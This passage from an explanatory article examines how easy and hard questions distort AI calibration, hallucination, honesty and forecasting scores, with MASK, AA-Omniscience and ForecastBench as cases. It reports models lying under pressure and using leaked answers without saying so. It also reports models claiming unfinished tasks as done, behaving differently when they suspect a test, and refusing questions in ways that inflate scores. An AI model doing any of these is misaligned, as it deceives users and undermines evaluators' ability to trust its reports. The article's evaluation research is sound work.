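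Their own method gives an answer 100% confidence if enough of five checkpoints from different stages of training agree on it, and 0% otherwise. On questions people had typed into Google, it had an ECE of 0.33 and a MacroCE of 0.32. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all confidences less extreme, had an ECE of 0.05 and a MacroCE of 0.43.

They then asked 20 people, five in each of four conditions, to judge whether a system's answers to 100 questions were right. The participants' F1 score, which combines the share of right answers they accepted with the share of accepted answers that were right, was 0.46 without confidence figures, 0.54 with temperature scaling and 0.58 with the new method. MacroCE ranked the two methods in the same order as these scores, but ECE did not.

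This is modest evidence for the score, because the new method also used more information. Agreement between checkpoints could help people in any format, including as a probability. A figure of 0% or 100% also applies the same cut-off to everybody, whereas a probability lets people choose their own. Someone choosing a film may accept an answer that is 60% likely to be right, but someone checking a drug dose should not.

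### Whose errors can define difficulty

A tester can define difficulty by anything that doesn't depend on the scored model's own right and wrong answers, such as the subject, the margin allowed in an age-at-death question, or how often people or other models fail. A model may be able to identify a kind of question that others often get wrong, but it can't predict which of ten answers will be wrong when each has a 90% chance of being right.

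A tester who sorts questions by other models' errors should still keep the questions those models passed and report the two groups separately. Suppose the hard questions in the two-group example are the ones that other models failed. The model that always states 90% is overconfident by 30 points on those questions and underconfident by 9 points on the rest, and both errors are real. SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam discarded the questions that models passed, so nobody can make this comparison with the published sets.

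The other models should not be closely related to the one being scored. An earlier version of the same model may share much of its training data and many of its misconceptions, and so fail on nearly the same questions. This problem affects Grimbly's difficulty ratings less because they are based on up to 5,226 models, so no single model has much influence.

People's answers are another independent measure of difficulty. *GRACE* (2025) uses trivia questions with progressively easier clues, and records how many human teams in live competitions have answered correctly by each clue. Rewards and penalties are larger on early clues, so a model is penalized most for being confidently wrong when people are still unsure and least likely to notice the mistake. Human difficulty is an imperfect guide to model difficulty, because a fact that few people know may be easy for a model if it appeared often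 in the training data.

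## Truthfulness scores and what they divide by

Truthfulness scores are calculated from the number of questions a model answered correctly, the number it answered wrongly, and the number it withheld an answer to, for example by saying that it didn't know. Unlike calibration scores, they don't require a confidence figure for every answer. Researchers combine the three counts in several ways, and easy questions affect each combination differently.

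With $c$ correct answers, $w$ wrong ones and $u$ withheld ones out of $n$ questions, three common scores are

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{w}{n},\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-w}{n},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{w}{w+u}$$

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 hard questions right and 450 wrong, and declines to answer the other 150. A tester then adds easy questions, and the model gets them all right.

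| Test | Error rate | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hard questions | 45% | −5 | 75% |
| With 1,000 easy questions added | 22.5% | +47.5 | 75% |
| With 9,000 easy questions added | 4.5% | +89.5 | 75% |

The error rate falls because the same 450 wrong answers are divided by more questions. The net score rises because every easy question adds a point. The hallucination rate doesn't change because it leaves out correct answers. If every model gets the added questions right, the models' ranking stays the same on all three scores, but the gaps between them shrink on error rate and net score.

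Real models make occasional mistakes even on easy questions, and they rarely withhold those answers. If the model got 1% of the 9,000 easy questions wrong, its hallucination rate would rise to 78%. With 99,000 easy questions, the hallucination rate would reach 91%, while the error rate would fall to 1.4%. On a very easy test, the hallucination rate therefore mostly reflects mistakes in answers that the model had no reason to withhold.

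The model in the two-group example answers everything, so its hallucination rate is 100% on any mix of questions. When a tenth of the questions are hard, its error rate is 4.9% and its net score is 90.2. If it declined to answer the hard questions, its hallucination rate would drop to 8%, but its net score would also drop, to 88.2, because it gets more of the hard questions right than wrong.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

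Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy alone, which treats a wrong answer and a withheld one as equally bad. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this encourages developers to build models that guess. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right if it names a date and no chance if it admits that it doesn't know, so over thousands of questions, a model that guesses gets a higher score.

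OpenAI illustrates this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, its set of hard factual questions. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the first three.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Withheld | 1% | 52% |
| Net score | −51 | −4 |
| Hallucination rate | 99% | 33% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it declined to answer and got just one in 25 of them right, it would have matched o4-mini's accuracy. Two models can therefore have similar accuracy but very different numbers of wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show that accuracy scoring caused o4-mini to guess, because the two models differ in many other ways.

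The proposed fix is to penalise confident errors more than admissions of uncertainty, and to do so in the main benchmarks instead of adding a few specialised tests. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $k$ and a withheld one earns nothing, a model with a chance $q$ of being right gains from answering when

$$q-k(1-q)>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. The net score uses a penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold is too low to reveal the two-group model's overconfidence on hard questions, because its stated confidence (90%) and its actual accuracy (60%) are both above it. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. The model would still answer, because its stated confidence is 90%, and it would lose an average of 0.6 points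 on each hard question.

The right penalty depends on the use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, makes this distinction in the launch announcement for its benchmark *AA-Omniscience* (2025). It accepts that attempts which might fail can be useful in programming, where someone can run the code, but it objects to guessing about facts.

### AA-Omniscience

That benchmark reports accuracy, net score and hallucination rate side by side. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed or revised ambiguous ones, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough. Models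 answer without web search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if they are confident, and that withholding an answer is better than getting it wrong.

A grader model sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heat content of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. Partially correct answers don't change the net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, so a vague answer lowers that rate just as declining to answer does.

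At launch, only three of 36 models had a net score above 0, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Artificial Analysis announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer to a difficult question. That comparison depends on how difficult the questions are. GPT-5's figures imply a net score of about −10, and adding roughly 600 easy questions that it answered correctly, a tenth as many as the test already had, would have raised its score to about 0.

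By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Gemini 4 Carbon at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The next table adds results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the published scores, given that the net score is accuracy minus the error rate.

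| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12%* | 67 | 57%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5%* | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65%* | 17%* | 48 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48%* | 2%* | 46 | 4% |

Opus 5.5 and Argon have almost the same net score, but out of 100 questions, Opus gets about 17 more right and about 15 more wrong. Someone might prefer Opus if they can check the answers, but would probably prefer Argon otherwise.

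### The October 2026 revision

Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions in October 2026. It says the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, along with the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong.

Most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. The drop was small, averaging 2 points with a median of 0.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a minority of models must have lost considerably more than the rest. In the worked example, by contrast, removing the 1,000 easy questions from a test of 2,000 lowers the net score by 52.5 points.

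A model's score would fall from 42 to 40 if it had been getting one question in 30 right with certainty and the tester removed only those questions. This suggests the old test contained few questions that were easy for most models, as expected given that its writers had filtered for difficulty. But the new and corrected questions also affected the scores, and if they were easier than the ones they replaced, they could have hidden a larger drop from removing easy questions. The published average can't show how much each change contributed.

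Progress since launch is also hard to measure with these scores. The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, but the company also changed the questions and the grader model during that time. The best net score on the earlier questions had already reached 44 shortly before the revision, according to Artificial Analysis, so most of the improvement can't be due to the new questions.

### Leading the table by withholding

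LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%. On the benchmark's public questions, Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports an accuracy of 7.07%, a hallucination rate of 7.07% (the match is a coincidence) and a net score of 0.50. The model was therefore right on about 7% of the questions and wrong on 6.6%, and it withheld or only partly answered the other 86%. When it committed to an answer, it was wrong almost half the time. Claude Fable 5.2 was right on about 87% of the questions it committed to, yet its hallucination rate is about seven times as high as LFM3-1.7B's.

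Before the revision, the lowest rate of all, 1%, belonged to another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Withholding answers is still better than giving wrong ones, as many small models do. In the same comparison by Liquid AI, Qwen3.5-4B answered more than twice as many questions correctly as LFM3-1.7B but got 73% wrong, for a net score of −57. LFM3-1.7B also improved greatly on its larger predecessor, LFM2.5-2.6B, whose net score was −33. Accuracy fell from 8.75% to 7.07%, so all of the improvement came from giving fewer wrong answers. For a model that can look things up, doing so at the right times may help more than storing a few extra facts.

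The hallucination rate doesn't penalize a model for withholding too many answers. A withheld answer adds to the denominator but not the numerator, so it lowers the rate even if the model would have been right. If the model refused half of the easy questions in the test with 1,000 hard and 1,000 easy ones, its hallucination rate would fall from 75% to 41%, although it would be no less likely to make things up. Its error rate would stay at 22.5%. Only its net score would get worse, dropping from 47.5 to 22.5.

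Even on the net score, a model that never answers gets 0, which would have placed it fourth of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged this but considered it a rare problem because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. The best models now score far above 0, so refusing everything would no longer put a model near the top.

The two components that Artificial Analysis includes in its overall Intelligence Index can also reward refusals. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. Fable 5.2's scores correspond to about 2,370 right answers and 360 wrong ones out of 3,000 questions, which contribute 10.04 points to the index. If the model refused 100 of the questions it now gets right, its accuracy would fall to 76% and its hallucination rate to 49%, and the contribution would rise to 10.10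 points. The gain is trivial, but a measure of reliability shouldn't rise when a model refuses questions it can answer.

### Each model has its own unknowns

Even when no model refuses too much, hallucination rates are also hard to compare because each covers only the questions that model failed to answer correctly. This set differs between models, making up about a fifth of the test for Fable 5.2 and more than nine tenths for LFM3-1.7B.

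The questions left over may also differ in kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, but a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. A strong model's remaining questions probably include many that it half knows, which are the hardest to recognise as unknown.

Learning can therefore raise the hallucination rate. Suppose the model with 400 right, 450 wrong and 150 withheld answers learns the answers to 100 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 500 right, 450 wrong and 50 withheld. Its error rate is unchanged and its net score rises from −5 to +5, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 90%. If it had instead learned the answers to 100 of the questions it used to get wrong, its hallucination rate would have fallen to 70%.

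Two Claude models show how this can exaggerate a difference. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 63.6% for Fable 5 and 72.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. These figures imply that wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Accuracy rose by the same 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. The hallucination rate rose by 9 points because its denominator, the questions not answered correctly, was only about a third of the test and shrank as accuracy rose.

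Publishing the three counts for each model lets readers calculate whichever score suits their use. It is also simpler than comparing the two models only on questions that both failed, which would again select questions by outcome.

### Errors in ordinary use

Benchmarks like these select for difficult questions, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often people receive false answers in everyday use. A developer could estimate that by checking a sample of real conversations, but the result would depend heavily on what people asked. If the model in the worked example gets every easy question right and 45% of the hard ones wrong, its error rate is 9% when a fifth of the questions are hard and 4.5% when a tenth are. A developer who gained many new users with easy questions could therefore report a halved error rate without having improved the model.

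In conversations, the score also depends on whether it counts statements or responses, because one response can make many claims. Suppose each response contains 19 easy statements, all true, and one hard statement that is false 45% of the time. Then 2.25% of the statements are false, but 45% of the responses contain a falsehood. The easy statements lower the first figure just as easy questions lower an error rate, and adding more well-known facts to each response would lower it further. A reader who relies on the whole response needs the second figure.

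## Honesty tests that give the model no reason to mislead

An honesty question is also easy if the model knows the answer and has no reason to give a different one. A model that would deny a product's defects if instructed to will still tell a student that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Honest and dishonest models give the same answer, so the question doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppose a model lies in 40% of the test cases that pressure it to lie and in none of the others. If a share $s$ of the cases involves pressure, its honesty score is $1-0.40\,s$. When a tenth of the cases involve pressure, this model scores 96%, and a model that lies half as often under pressure scores 98%. On the pressured cases alone, they would score 60% and 80%.

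As with calibration, such an average is right only if the test matches real use, and the share of conversations that involve pressure depends on who deploys the model. If a company tells the model to conceal a defect, every conversation about the product involves pressure, and the model would lie to customers 40% of the time.

TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, asks about things that many people get wrong. Models learn from what people write, and at first larger models scored worse because they repeated more misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recount that still larger models reversed this trend, and scores then rose with scale. Once a model can tell that a myth is false, a plain question about it gives the model no reason to repeat it. By 2025 most leading models did well on truthfulness tests, yet the ten that Ren and colleagues highlight lied in 27% to 63% of cases under pressure.

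### How MASK adds pressure

Each of the 1,500 examples in the MASK benchmark pairs a checkable proposition, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%", with a human-written prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it. Some prompts supply private facts and encourage the model to tell the user otherwise. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, stand by an earlier false statement or write disinformation. The prompt writers avoided claims of new evidence because these might change the model's belief instead of giving it a reason to lie.

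The researchers establish the model's belief by asking it about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. They skip this step in about a quarter of the examples, where the prompt states the facts. They use a grader model to extract what each response asserts, and a program to compare the statement made under pressure with the belief. When the researchers graded 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result in 86.4%.

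Only a contradiction counts as a lie, and the honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. An evasive answer or a missing belief therefore raises the score as much as an honest statement. The last two columns here are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Honesty score | Honest, as a share of honest and lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
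| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0% | 18% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

The paper's text puts the highest rate of explicit honesty at 46%, slightly below the 47.6% in its full results.

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score in those results. It held a correct belief on only 23% of the propositions, and a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. This accounts for part of the finding that honesty falls as training compute rises. When Ren and colleagues dropped the examples without a belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative. They told a reader on the forum LessWrong that they kept those examples in the main score because dropping them would leave a different set for each model. Hallucination rates have the same problem.

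Some of the pressured prompts are also easy. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of prompts in a single run, and on 63.0% at least once in ten runs. If every prompt had the same 44.5% chance of producing a lie, nearly all of them would have produced one within ten runs. Instead, 37% never did, in some cases because GPT-4o had no belief to contradict.

The strictness of a fixed limit on the lie rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts. In 2025 the AI company xAI set itself a limit of 50% on MASK, and its model Grok Code Fast 1 then had a lie rate of 71.9%, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Adding an equal number of questions that put no pressure on the model to lie would have cut that figure to about 36%.

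### Scores since 2025

The best models now lie far less often on *MASK*. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72%, and the top score in October 2026 was 96.3%. The model in the opening example also scored about 96%, but it lied in 40% of the cases that involved pressure. Every case in *MASK* involves pressure, so the top model lies in about 4% of pressured cases.

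The top score on Scale AI's *MASK* table has hardly changed since September 2025, when it was 96.1%, and four models now share first place because their margins of error overlap. MASK may be becoming too easy to separate the strongest models. Its prompts were developed by testing them on seven models from 2024, and newer models may simply resist those particular approaches. A model can also score well while being evasive. According to Scale Labs, 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or lack a belief, so a model with a score of 96% may state its belief openly only 61% to 71% of the time.

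*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews an independent test of seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with compute, and most of the models were about as honest as the 2025 trend predicted, or less honest. Two were much more honest than predicted and also among the most accurate, so more capable models don't have to lie more.

Among Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Opus 4.6 90.3% and Sonnet 4.6 89.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the company's April report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for the Claude models since Mythos Preview. When a system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) steered it towards false claims, the model more often wrote that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. Its written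 reasoning labelled the claims false but "low-harm".

The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more honest than earlier models in an automated audit of simulated conversations. The audit looks mainly for deception that nobody requested. The model also claimed less often to have finished tasks that it hadn't. Honesty improved on the audit but declined on MASK, so a report that gave only one of these results would have left out a change in the opposite direction.

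The task itself can also give a model a reason to mislead. Anthropic gave its models coding problems whose solutions could be found in the files, and checked whether they told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without saying so 70.1% of the time. Mythos Preview did so even more often, despite its excellent MASK score, although the sample was small. MASK covers only false statements, not omissions, so a good score is weak evidence of this kind of honesty.

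Pressure in a test also has to seem real. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because these make a prompt look like a test in which nobody would be deceived. That precaution may no longer be enough. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. This could raise honesty scores if the model behaves better because it suspects a test, or lower them if it goes along with a false claim because it thinks no one will be misled.

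### Questions that invite an invented answer

A question about a person who doesn't exist puts milder pressure on the model, which can answer by making something up. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, used 3,000 questions that test the limits of what a model can know. A quarter are about made-up people, places, works and ideas, and another quarter are about events after the model's training data ended. The rest ask for obscure but documented facts, or for a value that the researchers blacked out in a document they supplied.

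These tests measure what is called "epistemic honesty", meaning that a model makes claims with confidence in proportion to its evidence. This is broader than honesty in MASK, which concerns whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, because a model that invents a biography may have no belief that contradicts it.

A program sorts each response into one of four classes: refusal, hedged answer, unqualified right answer or unqualified wrong answer. If $c$ of $n$ responses are unqualified and right, and $w$ are unqualified and wrong, the three sub-scores are

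$$R=1-\frac{c+w}{n},\qquad A=1-\frac{w}{n},\qquad C=1-\mathrm{ECE}$$

for restraint, avoidance of falsehoods and calibration. ECE covers only the unqualified answers. The composite, called the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, is $0.30R+0.45A+0.25C$, with weights that the researchers fixed in advance.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of falsehoods | Calibration | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
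| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Nova Pro | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
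| Nova Micro | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The first two sub-scores differ only by $c/n$, the share of unqualified right answers. That share is zero for fabricated subjects and blacked-out values, about 5% for recent events and 24% for obscure facts. Over the whole test it averages about 7% and varies little between models, so the two sub-scores have a correlation of 0.99. Restraint therefore dominates the composite. Calibration adds separate information. For example, GPT-5.4-mini gave an unqualified false answer to 63% of the questions, but its confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong than any other model's except Claude 5 Sonnet's.

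The ranking also depends on the kind of question. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on fabricated subjects and first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on fabricated subjects and eleventh on blacked-out documents. A model that declines to invent an institute may still invent a figure missing from a contract.

An earlier version of the calibration sub-score included refusals, and the researchers had told the models to report 0% confidence whenever they gave no answer. A refusal with 0% confidence counts as perfectly calibrated, so refusals lowered ECE just as easy questions do. Removing refusals cut Nova Micro's calibration score by 0.225. It raised Claude 5 Sonnet's by 0.145, because that model had often reported high confidence after refusing, probably as a rating of its decision to refuse.

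The absolute scores are less reliable than the broad ranking. Two people sorted 560 of the responses by hand, and the program understated restraint by 14 points compared with their agreed labels. This gap was about 12 points smaller for the Claude models than for the others, which exaggerates the Claude models' lead. The same four Claude models still took the top four places with the human labels, but this check had only 40 responses per model. The models had to answer without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to their reasoning modes.

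### Easy questions as controls

Şenol and colleagues also gave the models 259 deliberately easy questions. They took documents from the blacked-out set, restored the missing value and asked for it again. The models answered 99.2% correctly, with at most five errors each, and the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. GPT-5.4-mini got every question right but came twelfth of 14 on the composite. Claude 5 Sonnet, which came first, made one error.

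This shows that the weaker models can read a value off a page, so an inability to do so doesn't explain their low composites. Low composites could still be linked to capability in general, since a harder test might have separated the models. The result also shows how little an easy test can reveal about honesty. If nine in ten questions came from the easy set and one in ten from the main test, Claude 5 Sonnet would avoid unqualified falsehoods about 98% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini about 94%, compared with 84% and 37% on the main test alone.

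A test made only of questions that a model shouldn't answer has the opposite fault of rewarding a model for refusing everything. A model that refused all 3,000 questions would get full marks for restraint and for avoiding falsehoods. Its composite score would be undefined because it would have no answers to calibrate. But if it answered one question correctly with 100% confidence and refused the rest, it would score almost exactly 1, compared with 0.81 for the best real model.

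Easy questions solve this problem if they serve as controls and are scored separately. In the matched documents, the models held back 96.6% of the time when the value was missing and answered correctly 99.2% of the time when it was there. They did both on 95.8% of the pairs, so they were responding to the missing information. These documents may have been easier than average, because the whole category's mean composite of 0.68 implies that models held back on at most 91% of its questions.

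The other three kinds of question have no such controls. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, showed more restraint than any other model except Claude 4.5 Haiku. It may be good at recognising fabricated names, or it may refuse all unfamiliar names, including those of real people. To find out, a tester would need to ask about obscure real people too. The other two kinds would similarly need questions about events before the training cutoff and about well-known facts.

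### The difference that pressure makes

Peirce's score for tornado forecasts, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, suggests how to combine the two kinds of question. For refusals, the equivalent is

$$D=P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{unanswerable})-P(\text{refuse}\mid\text{answerable})$$

A model that either refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. On the matched documents, the models together score at least 0.958, because they refused 96.6% of the unanswerable versions and at most 0.8% of the answerable ones.

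The equivalent measure for lying is the rate at which a model contradicts its own belief under pressure minus the rate at which it does so without pressure. In the opening example, the difference is 40 percentage points for one model and 20 for the other, regardless of how many unpressured questions the test contains.

MASK comes close to measuring the effect of pressure, since it compares each pressured statement with neutral answers about the same fact. But the pressured prompt may ask for a press release or a speech, while the neutral question just asks for the fact. A better control would request the same press release without the incentive to mislead. If a model contradicted its belief in 30% of the pressured versions and 5% of the controls, pressure would account for 25 percentage points. The other 5 could come from the format, unstable answers or grading mistakes. The last of these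 matters because the automatic and human grades disagree on 13.6% of examples.

Testers should report both lie rates along with the difference between them. A model that lies in 50% of cases with pressure and 30% of cases without it has the same 20-point difference as one that lies in 20% of cases with pressure and never without it, but it is far less honest. Including weak pressure can also shrink the difference. If a model never lies without pressure, doubling the number of pressured prompts by adding ones it always resists would cut a 40-point difference to 20. The tester therefore has to decide in advance what counts as strong pressure, for example by separating hints from direct instructions, and report the lie rate at each level.

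## Scoring confidence and honesty when question difficulty varies

Evaluations should report a model's lie rate separately with and without pressure, so that answers to the unpressured questions don't hide the lies it tells under pressure. They should likewise report confidence scores separately for easy and hard questions.

### A reporting procedure in five steps

1. State which population of questions the score should represent. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because the test questions are only a sample, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not in general. A company that wants to know how a model will serve its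 customers needs a sample of customers' questions.

2. Sort the questions into strata before scoring, without using the scored model's own right and wrong answers, because selecting by outcome can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Subject matter or the error rates of unrelated models can serve instead. In an honesty test, the strata are levels of pressure to mislead, with control questions in a stratum of their own.

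3. Report accuracy, calibration gap (average confidence minus accuracy) and skill against the stratum's own base rate. If the model can decline to answer, report the numbers of right, wrong and withheld answers too. For honesty, report honest, false and evasive statements.

4. Combine the strata with declared weights. The weights follow from the first step, so if nine in ten customer questions are easy, the easy stratum gets a weight of 0.9. Drop the signs of the gaps before averaging, so that underconfidence in one stratum can't cancel overconfidence in another. For skill, use the stratified formula, which divides the weighted Brier score by the weighted reference score. Publishing the separate results lets readers apply other weights.

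5. Give the number of errors and an interval beside every figure. The usual formula for a 95% interval works badly near 0% and 100%, where easy questions lie. For one error in 100 answers, it gives an error rate between −1% and 3%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 0.2% to 5.4%. If a test repeats each question in several versions, the interval has to treat them as one question. Grimbly did this by resampling whole questions, since resampling single answers would have made the results look too precise.

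### Raw and stratified scores for the two-group example

The table applies these steps to the test with 900 easy and 100 hard questions. The brackets hold approximate 95% intervals.

| | Wrong answers | Accuracy (%) | Calibration gap (points) | Brier skill score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, all questions pooled | 49 of 1,000 | 95.1 (93.6 to 96.3) | 3.0 (1.8 to 4.5) | +0.10 (0.08 to 0.12) | 0.88 (0.82 to 0.93) |
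| Easy stratum | 9 of 900 | 99.0 (98.1 to 99.5) | 0.0 (−0.5 to 0.9) | 0 (−0.004 to 0) | 0.50 |
| Hard stratum | 40 of 100 | 60.0 (50.2 to 69.1) | 30.0 (20.9 to 39.8) | −0.38 (−0.59 to −0.17) | 0.50 |
| Strata weighted 9 to 1 | 49 of 1,000 | 95.1 (94.0 to 96.2) | 3.0 (1.9 to 4.1) | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.11) | 0.50 |
| Strata weighted equally | 49 of 1,000 | 79.5 (74.7 to 84.3) | 15.0 (10.2 to 19.8) | −0.36 (−0.56 to −0.16) | 0.50 |

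The AUROC within each stratum has no interval because every comparison there is a tie.

The raw skill score has the narrowest interval of the nonzero skill scores, and the whole interval lies above zero. However, the mix of questions produced this apparent skill. The interval doesn't reveal this because it shows only how much the score would vary on another test with the same mix.

Equal weights widen the interval for accuracy, because half the result now comes from 100 questions. The tester could avoid this by choosing the number of questions in each stratum separately from the weights. With 500 easy and 500 hard questions, the margin of error under equal weights would fall from 4.8 points to 2.2. Even with weights of 9 to 1, the margin would fall from 1.1 points to 0.9, because results vary much more on hard questions than on easy ones.

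### A reference forecast for each question

Some hard questions are harder than others, so a reference that states one figure for a whole stratum is still coarse. Forecasting benchmarks can set a reference for every question, because the price in a prediction market serves as a probability. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores its market questions this way. If a forecaster states $p$, the market price is $m$ and the outcome is $o$, the comparison is

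$$d=(p-o)^2-(m-o)^2$$

and a negative $d$ means that the forecaster beat the market. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the benchmark's full formula, which adds the market's average squared error to every score. Suppose the price is 60%, a forecaster states 80% and the event happens. The squared errors are 0.16 for the market and 0.04 for the forecaster, so $d$ is −0.12. The score stays proper because nothing the forecaster says changes the market's error.

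A market price also accounts for how difficulty changes over time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena benchmark, notes that an event can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before the outcome, so raw Brier scores from those two times measure performance on different tasks. The benchmark therefore compares each forecast with the price at the same moment and drops forecasts made in the last three hours.

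*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum analysis, applied ForecastBench's rule to 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 forecasters, mostly AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The closest were Cassi, an AI system with an average $d$ of −0.022, and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), at −0.017.

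These results would be hard to see in raw Brier scores. About half the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, and the price alone scored 0.077, so a forecaster could get an excellent score by copying it.

Copying matters because ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price, though it is ten days older than the one it uses for scoring. On the benchmark's 100-point index, its baseline models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 71. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that access to the price made every model it tested converge on the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. That study hid the price from the models. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) also hid the price but still uses it to score them.

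The index also shows how changing the questions can undo the adjustment. ForecastBench adds the market's average squared error to a forecaster's average $d$, takes the square root, subtracts that from 1 and multiplies by 100. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and their average $d$ has stayed the same, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because newer questions raised the market's average squared error by 37%. Dominus sensibly recommends quoting the difference from the market instead.

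Even that difference depends somewhat on the mix of questions. A forecaster who agrees with the market on a near-certain event gets a $d$ of about 0, so many such events dilute any real advantage. Forecasters also did better relative to the market when its price was closer to 50%. Average $d$ differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain prices across all forecasters, and by 0.013 among those that matched or beat the market. Reporting $d$ separately by price range would show these differences.

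Small advantages take many questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show that if an event's true probability is $q$, the variance of $d$ is

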